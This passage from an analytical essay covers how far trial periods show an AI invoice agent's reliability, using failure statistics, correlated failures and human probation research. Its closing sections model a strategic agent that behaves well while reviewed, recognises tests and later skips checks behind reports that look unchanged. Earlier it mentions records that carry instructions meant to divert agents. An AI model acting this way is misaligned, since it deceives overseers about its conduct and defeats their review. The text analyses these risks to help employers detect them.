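After 2,000 invoices without a serious failure, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.5 per 1,000. If its clerks catch only half of such failures, the limit is 3 per 1,000. The real rate may be far lower than these limits, but the trial alone can't show that.

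Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, in software for aircraft and power stations. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if a system has run without failure for a time *t*₀, someone with no prior opinion of it should put the chance that it runs without failure for a further time *t* at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). By this formula, an agent that has worked for a month without failure has a one in two chance of getting through a second month and a 1 in 12 chance of getting through the other eleven months of the year.

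Assuming no prior opinion is harsh, since few employers start with none. But Littlewood and Strigini show that when there is a prior opinion, the conclusion depends mostly on it. After 1,000 hours of testing, an employer can conclude that a system will probably run for a million hours only if they more or less believed it from the start. A supplier's track record is a weak basis for such a belief. If a supplier's last five products were all reliable enough, and nothing else is known, the chance that the sixth will be is 6/7.

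Aircraft makers must keep catastrophic failures below one per billion hours. By the same formula, they would need to test for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure to have even odds of another billion hours without one.

Fixing the failures a trial reveals also brings smaller gains as the trial goes on. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Frequent faults show up early, and the faults found later are rarer, so each matters less. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

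A fix can also introduce a new fault. If the manufacturer rewrites the agent's instructions after a bad payment, the earlier months without a failure become weaker evidence that the agent is reliable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) advises retesting whatever a change to a prompt, model or tool affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold.

### A thousand copies of one agent

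Suppose a billing company runs 1,000 copies of the invoice agent for its customers, and each copy handles 100 invoices a day. If the agent fails seriously on one invoice in 1,000, the company will have about 100 serious failures a day, even though a trial of 500 invoices would probably have shown none.

A trial of 2,000 invoices with no serious failures is still compatible with 150 serious failures a day. To be 95% confident of fewer than one a day, the company needs about 300,000 invoices without a serious failure. The copies would process that many in their first three days, so the opening days of a large deployment are a bigger test than any earlier trial, with customers' money at stake. It would therefore be sensible to start with ten copies.

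The copies also tend to fail on the same tasks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had two agents work on thousands of tasks, one after the other. When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90.0% of the tasks where either failed. Both failed on about 36% of all tasks, compared with about 15% if their failures had been independent. Part of this overlap arose because the second agent worked from the first one's output, and with models from different companies the 90.0% fell only to 79%. But using a different model reduced the association in all three arrangements that Bhardwaj and colleagues tried.

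In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of one model judged the same teammate in the card game Hanabi. For the Claude models tested, all three copies were wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Different models share some failures too. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for any version of a program, so one version's failure makes another's more likely.

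Fifty copies are therefore still one candidate, and giving them more tasks improves the estimate of its failure rate only if the tasks differ. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read official hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times each. The best model made no mistakes in 90 runs, and the upper limit of its estimated failure rate was 3.6%. When the researchers counted chemicals instead of runs, the limit rose to 33.5%. Ten runs on acetone show whether a model handles acetone consistently, but they are weak evidence of how it will handle other chemicals.

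Failures on invoices cluster in the same way, because an agent that misreads one supplier's layout will probably misread it again. Suppose the 2,000 invoices come from 100 suppliers with 20 invoices each, and failures on invoices from the same supplier correlate at 0.2. A standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 417 independent invoices. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 7 failures per 1,000 invoices instead of 1.5.

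Shared faults also change the timing of failures. An average of 100 failures a day might mean 100 every day, or none for months and then thousands on the morning a tax rate changes.

### What never comes up in the trial

The detection formula assumes that the trial is a random sample of the agent's future work, but a one-month trial includes only the invoices that arrive that month. Suppose the agent will process 24,000 invoices over the year and fail on 24 of them, all involving year-end credit notes. Its average failure rate is one in 1,000, so the formula gives a trial of 2,000 invoices an 86% chance of revealing a failure. A trial in June would have no chance of revealing one, because no year-end credit notes arrive then.

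Littlewood and Strigini say that testing can support a forecast only if the test cases are representative, and they warn that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence that timing matters for language models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models. The rate of the typical kind varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks, so changes in users' requests may not explain all of the variation.

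Rare conditions can also combine. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models everyday tasks in simulated apps, then added four hazards:

- Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task.
- A record contains an instruction meant to divert the agent.
- A message asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- An app returns an error without indicating whether the agent's change went through.

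The average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when all four hazards were present. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 96.6% of the clean tasks and 56.0% of the hazardous ones. Lia and Dipta also tested each hazard alone to identify failures that appear only when hazards combine. An employer that tests each hazard separately would miss those failures.

A real trial may never produce the combination of conditions that causes a failure. If 2% of invoices have a disputed bank account, and the ledger independently returns an unclear error on 2% of invoices, both happen on about one invoice in 2,500. A month of 2,000 invoices has a 45% chance of containing no such case. If the failure also requires a third independent condition that is equally common, that chance rises to 98%.

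Permissions combine too, and here the employer decides which combinations exist. An agent that can only edit suppliers' bank details, or only release payments, may be safe while a clerk does the other task. Testing each permission separately for a month doesn't show whether an agent with both is safe.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in a test. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one if repeated 10,000 times. Each request therefore has its own failure probability, even if it has never failed, and a few requests have much higher probabilities than the rest.

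The method measures these probabilities and extrapolates from the ten highest. It assumes that each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability towards zero by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest of ten invoices would fail once in 10,000 runs and the riskiest of 100 once in 1,000. Without their minus signs, the natural logarithms of these probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. The forecast is then 5.2 for the riskiest of 1,000 invoices, or one failure in about 180 runs, and 3.9 for the riskiest of 10,000, or one in about 49.

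The chance of at least one failure across all the requests is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ),

which is the earlier detection formula with a separate probability for each task. It can be high even if no single request is very risky.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mostly on attempts to get Claude models to give instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. This is impressive for a sample a hundredth of the size, but a tenfold error could mean expecting one bad payment a month and getting ten. The small and large sets of requests also came from the same source, so the method can't account for requests that change over time, such as between June and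 December.

It is also harder to apply to an invoice agent. Researchers can often read the probability of a particular sentence directly from a model, but they have to run an agent many times to learn how often it mishandles an invoice. Better sampling reduces the work. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly shifts computation towards partial answers that look likely to end in failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a method that needs 5% of the usual number of samples. Both methods estimate how often a model writes something harmful, and neither paper shows that its method works for a month of ledger entries.

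OpenAI's approach is simpler and closer to a trial. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, deleted its last reply, and had the new model write one instead. They counted misbehaviour in the new replies and compared the rate with the rate after release. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

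The correlation somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Because the rates of different kinds of misbehaviour span several orders of magnitude, forecasts can be off by a factor of three and still put them in nearly the right order. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the simulation, though the simulation was usually better when a rate changed by half or more. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, with a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 and an actual rate of 35.2.

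The method also can't detect failures that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

The manufacturer could copy this approach, because it has last year's invoices and knows their outcomes. Replaying all 24,000 would take an agent little time and would include December. If no failures appeared and the invoices were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall from 1.5 to about 0.125 per 1,000. The replay needs a copy of the ledger that responds as the real one would, including when it returns errors. For GPT-5.4, most of the largest misses came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked.

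### Longer trials, harder cases and limited permissions

The most obvious remedy is a longer trial. It reduces the upper limit on the failure rate for the kinds of work that arrive during it, and a year-long trial covers every season. But lowering that limit tenfold takes ten times as many reviewed tasks. At 2,000 invoices a month, the manufacturer would need more than 12 years to show that serious failures occur on fewer than one invoice in 100,000.

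Deliberately harder cases reveal weaknesses much sooner, but it is difficult to estimate from them how often an agent will fail in ordinary use. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026), agents made a mistake in 41.79% of 10,000 exchanges, but the exchanges contained many traps, and the paper warns against reading the figure as a failure rate in real use. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) similarly notes that finding an input that makes a model fail doesn't show how often that failure occurs.

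An employer can estimate the rate of a rare failure by planting hard cases, if it knows how common those cases are in real work. Suppose the manufacturer plants 200 letters with false bank details and the agent falls for four, or 2%. If its records show about one real attempt per 2,000 invoices, the expected rate is 2% of 1 in 2,000, or one bad payment per 100,000 invoices. Without planted cases, this estimate would take hundreds of thousands of invoices. The estimate is rough, because four failures in 200 are compatible with anything from about one bad payment in 360,000 invoices to one in 40,000. It also covers only the kinds of fraud that somebody thought to plant, and it assumes that the agent treats planted letters like real ones, which is false if the agent deliberately behaves well during tests.

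Weighting failures by severity shows which rates are worth this effort to measure. If each of the nine ordinary mistakes costs $40 to correct, they cost $360 a month. A $400,000 loss on one invoice in 100,000 costs an average of $4 per invoice, or $8,000 a month. That is about 22 times the cost of the ordinary mistakes, but the trial month had only a 2% chance of revealing this failure.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores safety in this way, multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations. It leaves the result out of its overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1%. Its severity weights run only from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. The manufacturer's worst loss is 10,000 times its ordinary one,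 so money is a better scale where it applies. Weighting by severity still can't tell the manufacturer how often a failure it hasn't seen will happen. If it multiplies $400,000 by the upper limit from its clean month, 1.5 failures per 1,000 invoices, it gets a possible loss of $600 per invoice, but that figure mostly reflects how little the month could show about the true rate.

That calculation is more useful in reverse, with the employer setting the agent's permissions according to how many tasks people have reviewed. If the manufacturer will accept an average loss of up to $1 per invoice from serious failures, it can use the rule of three to calculate the largest payment the agent may make alone.

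| Reviewed invoices without a serious failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Largest payment without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 |

If clerks catch only half the failures, the payment limits should be half as high. If one serious failure occurs, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, and the limits fall by more than a third. The manufacturer should fix these numbers in advance, because a manager who checks the record daily and raises the limit whenever the record looks good will raise it too soon.

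The reviewed invoices have to include large ones. The agent can prepare every payment from the first day while a clerk approves those above the limit, and the clerk's reviews count as evidence for the next step. A company with many copies of the agent also needs a cap on their total daily payments, because 1,000 copies with the same fault and a limit of $1,000 each could lose $1 million by making one bad payment each.

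Expanding an agent's permissions gradually limits the damage a single failure can do, even if every estimate of that failure's probability is wrong. It doesn't make the agent more reliable, and it can't show that the agent will stay reliable when conditions change.

Under the rule in the table, the agent could make a $400,000 payment alone only after 1.2 million clean invoices, which would take 50 years. For payments of that size, the manufacturer needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent. British guidance for nuclear power, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, never let an operator assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms. A second copy of the agent would be a poor safeguard, since it would probably believe the same letter. A clerk who phones the supplier on the number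 already on file before any change of bank details would stop most of these frauds.

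## Whether work during the trial is typical of work afterwards

A trial's results describe the agent under trial conditions, which may not last, however many invoices the trial covers. For people, these conditions often change after the trial. A clerk on probation may check every invoice twice and, a year later, check most of them once. Psychologists distinguish typical performance, the level of work someone sustains over time without special pressure, from maximum performance, the level they reach in a short period when they know they are being assessed and try hard.

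Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction between typical and maximum performance to jobs in 1988. According to Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), workers perform at their maximum when they know they are being assessed, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to concentrate only briefly. Under these conditions nearly everyone tries hard, so differences in results mostly reflect ability. On an ordinary day, people also differ in how much of their time they spend working, how hard they work, and whether they keep it up.

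Most situations fall between typical and maximum performance. A clerk who takes a test of 20 invoices gives close to maximum performance. A clerk on six months' probation also knows about the assessment and wants to pass, but may find it hard to make a special effort every day for that long.

### How closely people's best work matches their usual work

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' everyday speed and accuracy with their results in an assessment lasting a few minutes. In *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, Cascio and Aguinis (2001) report that staff were more likely to work at their maximum when they knew they were being watched closely, and that maximum and typical performance correlated only slightly. A shop that promoted the cashiers who were fastest in the assessment would often have passed over those who were fastest on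 a normal day.

Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance*, combined the available studies and found a corrected correlation of 0.42 between the two. At that correlation, if an employer kept the half of its staff with the best maximum performance, about 64% of them would also be in the better half for typical performance. Ability was more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance. The correlation between typical and maximum performance varied with task complexity, the type of performance measure and the study setting. The timing features they examined made no meaningful difference, which casts some doubt on the idea that maximum performance has to be measured over a short period.

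The 0.42 figure is probably rough. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) quotes Sackett's own complaint that few studies had directly measured the link. A fair comparison needs reliable measures of both, taken on the same kind of work at the same time. Field studies usually don't meet these conditions, and a short laboratory study can't show how people work over the long term.

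Klehe and Anderson's experiment is one of the cleaner comparisons of watched and unwatched work, and its task was close to clerical work. For an hour and a half, 138 students looked up the prices of computer products on two retailers' websites, and had to tell apart products whose names differed by one letter. They worked alone, on computers with games and open internet access. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came in, watched for five minutes, and left.

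| | Alone, first period | Watched | Alone, second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of performance with time on the task | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of performance with knowledge | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The students found 34% more prices per minute while the experimenter watched than before, and the rate fell again afterwards. Time on the task mattered most when they were alone, and knowledge when they were watched. In the second period alone they worked less hard than in the first but found about as many prices, probably because they had learned better ways to search. An employer who looks only at output could easily miss a fall in effort, because experience makes up for it.

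The ranking of the students changed as well, though less than one would expect from the figure of 0.42. Performance in the two periods when students worked alone correlated at 0.73. Performance in the watched minutes, which came between those periods, correlated at 0.65 with the first and 0.49 with the second. Correcting for the unreliability of all three measures raises these figures to about 1, 0.90 and 0.72. The students who did best when watched were mostly the ones who did best alone, at least within one afternoon. People don't always perform better when they are assessed. Klehe and Latham count two laboratory experiments in which people did better under maximum conditions and one in which they didn't.

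### What a hiring test misses

Klehe and Latham studied 167 MBA students whose classmates rated their teamwork. Ability and motivation both predicted typical teamwork, but only ability predicted teamwork during a five-day period used to measure maximum performance. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007) reports that mental ability was related to maximum but not typical performance among 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees.

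Employers usually test applicants under conditions that draw out their maximum performance, then later judge them on their typical performance. Cascio and Aguinis suggest that this mismatch may partly explain why hiring methods rarely reach a validity much above 0.50. Suppose a test correlates at 0.60 with maximum performance, which correlates at 0.42 with typical performance. If the test provides no other information about typical performance, its validity for predicting typical performance is 0.60 × 0.42, or about 0.25.

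The difference between typical and maximum performance may also help explain why structured interviews rank above work samples in the revised validity table. A work sample measures what people can do, while interviewers often ask what they did or would do. In an earlier study of 79 of the MBA students, Klehe and Latham found that two kinds of structured interview predicted typical teamwork significantly better than maximum teamwork. The sample was small and the study covered one kind of behaviour, so this explanation is only plausible.

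### What happened when probation ended at an Italian bank

People may not relax into their usual habits during a trial, even though it lasts much longer than a test. *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2005) provides evidence of this from 545 men and 313 women whom a large Italian bank hired for white-collar jobs between January 1993 and February 1995. Protection against dismissal began only after the twelfth week. Ichino and Riphahn recorded weekly absences for a year and found that they rose once protection began. Their 2001 working paper on the same staff reports that days absent per week more than doubled.

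An employer that used the first 12 weeks to forecast absence would have been badly wrong. A recruit who missed one day in ten weeks during probation would be expected to miss about five days in a full year. If the rate doubled after probation, the recruit would miss more than ten.

The timing of the increase is the main reason to attribute it to protection. During their first year, new staff learn how often their colleagues stay at home and whether anyone minds, but they learn this at different speeds, so absence would rise gradually over several months rather than jump in week 13. A flu epidemic would not explain the jump either, because the bank hired these people over two years and their thirteenth weeks fell on many different dates. If the bank had dismissed those who were absent most during probation, absence among the rest should have been lower afterwards, which would make the increase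 more striking.

However, all the staff gained protection in week 13, so anything else that regularly changed then, such as the end of induction training, would produce the same pattern. Some recruits may have come to work ill during probation, in which case part of the increase is normal sick leave. And a worker who is absent more often doesn't necessarily make more mistakes when present.

The bank's staff kept their absences down for 12 weeks, far longer than a cashier's test lasts. This fits Beus and Whitman's finding that timing matters little. Doubling the probation period may only postpone the rise in absences by 12 weeks.

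However, a change in everyone's behaviour doesn't necessarily change their ranking. New York's beginning teachers were on probation too, and their early results still predicted their later ones. If every worker's absences double after probation, an employer that kept the workers who were absent least has still kept the right ones, but it has underestimated how often they will be absent. That kind of underestimate matters more to the finance director, who has only one agent to judge.

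### Why effort is highest while the employer is still learning

People may work hardest early on even when there is no set date for protection to begin. The economist Bengt Holmström explained why in his career concerns model. An employer can't observe ability, so it infers ability from output, which also depends on effort and luck. A recruit who works harder produces more, looks more able, and can expect better pay later.

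The employer in this model knows that recruits make a special effort and allows for that when it judges them. But recruits still have to make the effort, because anyone who worked at a normal pace would look less able than they are.

The reward for extra effort shrinks as the employer becomes more certain of a recruit's ability. Suppose the variance due to luck in one month's output is four times the variance in ability among recruits. One extra unit of output in the first month then raises the employer's estimate of ability by 0.2 units. In the twelfth month it raises the estimate by only about 0.06, because the employer already has 11 months of output to judge from. If ability itself keeps changing, the employer never finishes learning, and some of the incentive for extra effort remains.

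This model predicts a gradual decline in effort, since employers learn gradually. The threat of dismissal explains the bank's figures better, though both motives can operate at once. The model also suggests that an employer with records of past recruits can correct for the decline by calculating how much their results usually fell after probation and subtracting that from the next recruit's probation results.

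### What carries over to an agent

An agent that processes invoices doesn't get tired of the work, and there is no good reason to assume that it wants job security. If its configuration and stored notes stay the same, it should handle a given invoice in the tenth month much as it did in the first week, apart from random variation in the model's output. Some models can recognise tests and might behave differently in them. A more ordinary problem is that a trial can make an agent look better than it is because the people working with it take more care than usual.

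During the trial, someone straightens a crooked scan before the agent receives it, and a clerk answers the agent's question about a missing order within a minute. Six months later, the clerk has other work, so a similar question waits until the next day, and the agent may have to post the invoice without an answer.

The mix of work can change too. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 trial invoices were routine and 100 were difficult, and the agent got four of the routine ones and five of the difficult ones wrong, for a total of nine mistakes. If the manufacturer then also gives the agent the invoices from its awkward suppliers, so that 300 invoices a month are difficult, the agent will make about 19 mistakes a month. Its overall error rate will roughly double, even though it is as accurate as before on each kind of invoice.

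If the mix of routine and difficult invoices in the trial differs from the mix expected afterwards, an employer can record the agent's error rate on each type separately and weight the rates by the expected mix. Someone has to decide what counts as difficult before seeing the agent's mistakes.

The closest equivalent to human effort in an agent is the amount of computing it uses. Many models have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering, and the buyer pays for that reasoning. If a company uses the highest setting during the trial and then lowers it to save money, it is no longer using the configuration it tested, even if the agent's name stays the same.

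*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the effort setting matters. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions, and each model tried every question six times. At high effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon could be expected to answer all four versions correctly on four tries each in 80.5% of families, compared with 63.1% at low effort. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 67.6% to 35.3%.

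An employer could easily miss such a drop. At both settings, the models could still solve nearly every family at least once, so a quick check of whether the agent can do the work would show no change. The employer can't rely on experience with a similar model either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points at low effort, but its successor GPT-6.2 Astra lost at least 18. The size of the drop also depends on the type of task. Gemini 4 Carbon lost 42 points at low effort on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only three on visual ones.

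### Consistency across repeated tries

Kelly and colleagues' results also show how much a single good attempt can overstate what a model does reliably. The table lists the top five models, with Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison.

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all four tries at a question | Correct on four tries at all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
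| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. Opus trailed the leader by less than seven points on one try and by 29 points on the strictest measure.

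Some of this fall occurs because 16 tries give a model more chances to fail than one. If the top five models had made mistakes completely at random, they would have been right all 16 times in only about 60% of families. They did much better because a model tends to get the same few questions wrong repeatedly.

Changing the question lowered these five models' scores more than repeating it did. Their average fell only from 96.9% to 95.5% when they had to answer the same question four times, and most of the total drop came from adding the other three versions. In most of the families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed on just one version and answered the other three correctly every time. If the same is true of invoices, three correct postings from one supplier are weak evidence that an agent will post the fourth correctly when the supplier moves the discount to a different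 line.

Rerunning the agent whenever its first attempt looks wrong, and keeping the better result, hides this kind of inconsistency. The top five models all scored 100% when solving at least one version on at least one of the 16 tries counted as success. The trial should therefore count the first attempt, unless the agent will also get a second one in everyday use and someone will be there to notice that it needs one.

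The quality of the input matters for the same reason. Misread images accounted for about 73% of the wrong answers. On the strictest measure, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on families of text questions and 64% to 89% on families of questions with images. An agent that receives electronic invoices during its trial and photographs of paper ones afterwards could well become less reliable.

The 86% can't be assumed to hold for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, and the models answered in one step without tools. An agent that can look up the order again may catch its own mistake, but a longer task gives it more chances to make one. People aren't perfectly consistent either. When four people each attempted the original question from every family, 90.8% of their answers were correct, and they weren't required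 to repeat it.

### A test of whether the trial conditions matter

To find out how much the trial conditions improved the agent's results, an employer can give it the same tasks under different conditions. This is hard with people, because a clerk who has processed an invoice once will remember it. An agent can process the same invoices many times if the employer restores its memory and a copy of the ledger to the same starting state before each run.

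The manufacturer could use the 2,000 invoices from the trial month, in their original form, and run them four times. Two runs would have trial-level support, with cleaned scans, high computing effort and quick answers to questions. The other two would have the support that the agent will get next year. Within each pair, the instructions would mention a clerk's review in one run and leave it out of the other, along with any visible approval step. The results might look like this:

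| Mistakes in 2,000 invoices | Review mentioned | Review not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Trial support | 9 | 10 |
| Everyday support | 24 | 26 |

In this example, the level of support greatly affects the number of mistakes, and mentioning review has almost no effect. Because each run uses the same invoices, the manufacturer can compare the results invoice by invoice. Suppose that, with review mentioned, the agent got seven invoices wrong under both levels of support, two only with trial support and 17 only with everyday support. If support made no difference, a split as uneven as 17 to two would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. The director should plan for about 24 mistakes a month, the total with everyday support, rather than the nine made with trial support.

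The manufacturer should also repeat one of the runs without changing anything. If identical runs produce 9 mistakes and then 15, a small difference between two conditions is weak evidence that the conditions caused it.

A large difference between the columns would need interpreting. An agent whose instructions mention a reviewer might post more doubtful invoices and leave the clerk to decide, which is a sensible division of work. It might also take more care. Finding no difference would be reassuring only about the signs of review that the manufacturer removed, since a model might recognise a trial from other signs.

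If support matters, the manufacturer can restore one part of it at a time in further runs. Suppose high computing effort alone reduces the 24 mistakes to 14. At $40 a mistake, this saves $400 a month. If the extra computing costs ten cents an invoice, or $200 a month, the manufacturer should keep paying for it after the trial. Cleaning every scan by hand, however, may cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

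Replayed invoices can't fully reproduce a busy office, where the clerk who knows about a disputed delivery may be on holiday. The manufacturer could run the last week of the live trial with only everyday support and report that week separately. A week with about 500 invoices and perhaps six mistakes would give only a rough estimate of the error rate, but the manufacturer could use the log of questions that nobody answered in time to see where the agent had depended on unusually attentive colleagues.

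## Whether a trial would reveal strategic behaviour

An agent may do good work in its trial to pass, while being disposed to act differently later. Giving it everyday scans and slower answers doesn't rule out such strategic behaviour. Such an agent might check every delivery record carefully during the trial because clerks read its discrepancy reports. Once they stop reading them, it might stop checking and write reports that look the same as before.

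### Faking and integrity tests in human hiring

Job applicants also misrepresent themselves to employers. In *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, Levashina and Campion (2007) found that over 90% of student job candidates had faked to some degree in interviews, though this included mild exaggeration. Between 28% and 75%, depending on the type of behaviour, had done something closer to lying.

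In *Honest and Deceptive Impression Management in the Employment Interview*, Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina (2015) had 246 professional and 270 novice interviewers look for applicants' attempts to make a good impression, which psychologists call impression management. The interviewers often missed these attempts, especially the deceptive ones, and experience didn't help.

A trial is harder to fake than an interview because the candidate has to do the job. A clerk who can't match an invoice to an order won't be able to hide it for a month. But a dishonest clerk who can do the work only has to refrain from stealing until the trial is over.

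Employers worried about theft sometimes use an integrity test, a questionnaire about attitudes to dishonesty, past misconduct or related traits such as dependability. In the revised estimates from Sackett and colleagues, these tests have a mean validity of 0.31 for overall job performance, down from 0.41 in the 1998 review. Validity varies widely across settings, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and in one setting in ten it is below 0.05, which makes the test practically useless there.

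Employers that buy integrity tests usually care more about misconduct than about overall performance. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, pooled 104 studies and looked at misconduct separately. The tests' average corrected validity for predicting misconduct was 0.32. It was 0.42 in studies where staff reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 in studies that used employers' records.

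The higher figure is probably inflated, because people who admit dishonest attitudes in a test are also likely to admit dishonest acts in a survey. The lower figure is probably too low, because employers' records contain only detected misconduct. Neither figure helps much with careful thieves, who choose answers that look good on both questionnaires and seldom appear in the records. The closest equivalent to these tests for an AI agent is asking how cautious it is, but in Contreras's study the models' answers to such questions didn't predict how cautiously they behaved.

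### When an agent does better to wait

A simple model of incentives shows why a strict trial can miss strategic behaviour. Suppose an agent gains *a* if it misbehaves now. Reviewers catch misconduct with probability *d*, and an agent they catch forfeits *V*, the value of passing the trial. An agent that behaves well gets *V*. An agent that misbehaves gets *a* plus a 1 − *d* chance of *V*. Misconduct during the trial therefore pays only if

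*a* > *dV*.

If *a* is 1, *V* is 10 and *d* is 0.5, misconduct gains 1 and costs 5 on average, so the agent waits.

The model applies even to an agent that doesn't want anything. As *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out, a system only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically. The paper's example is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road because their software detected the tests. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but training could give a language model a similar habit that nobody intended.

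Economists have studied this kind of strategic behaviour in people for decades. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses situations in which one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge only by the other's behaviour. The second party benefits from building a reputation for being reliable and useful. The paper also describes the circumstances in which that party later benefits from exploiting its reputation.

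A reputation can be worth building even in a trial with a known end. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small doubt about the other side's motives is enough to make a reputation worth building from the start. If everyone knew everyone else's motives, nobody would behave well in the last round for the sake of their reputation, so there would be no point in doing so in the round before, and so on back to the first. The finance director has such a doubt. Most agents are probably what they seem, so a clean record earns trust, and an agent that isn't what it seems can earn trust the same way.

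Stricter review can therefore reveal less. When reviewers catch half of all misconduct, the agent in the example waits, and the trial exposes nothing. If they caught only 9%, its expected loss would be 0.9, so it would misbehave, and the trial would expose 9% of such agents. As long as agents know how closely reviewers are looking, no level of review exposes more than *a*/*V* of them, or 10% in this example. Strict review still prevents misconduct while it lasts, which alone may be worth the clerks' time.

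The formula uses the agent's estimate of *d*, which can be wrong. If the agent estimates that reviewers catch 5% of misconduct, it misbehaves. If they actually catch 80%, the trial exposes four in five such agents. Checks that the agent doesn't know about are therefore much more informative than announcing that every entry will be read.

Whether the agent waits also depends on the size of the temptation. In a limited-permission trial the agent may pay only small invoices, which keeps *a* low. If a large payment were worth 8 to the agent, it wouldn't wait, because 8 is more than 5. So the limits that protect the manufacturer's money also weaken the evidence from a clean record. Planting a large invoice in a copy of the ledger would tempt the agent without risking that money, provided the agent believes the invoice is real.

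### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 agents, or 5%, are strategic and that the other 950 all pass the trial cleanly. If 90% of the strategic agents behave well throughout the trial and reviewers catch the rest, 45 strategic agents get a clean record. They make up 4.5% of the 995 agents with clean records. If only 20% of the strategic agents behave well throughout, 10 get a clean record, and their share falls to 10 in 960, or about 1%.

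| Chance that a strategic agent gets a clean record | Still strategic after a clean trial, if 5% were before | Same, if 20% were before |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 4.8% |

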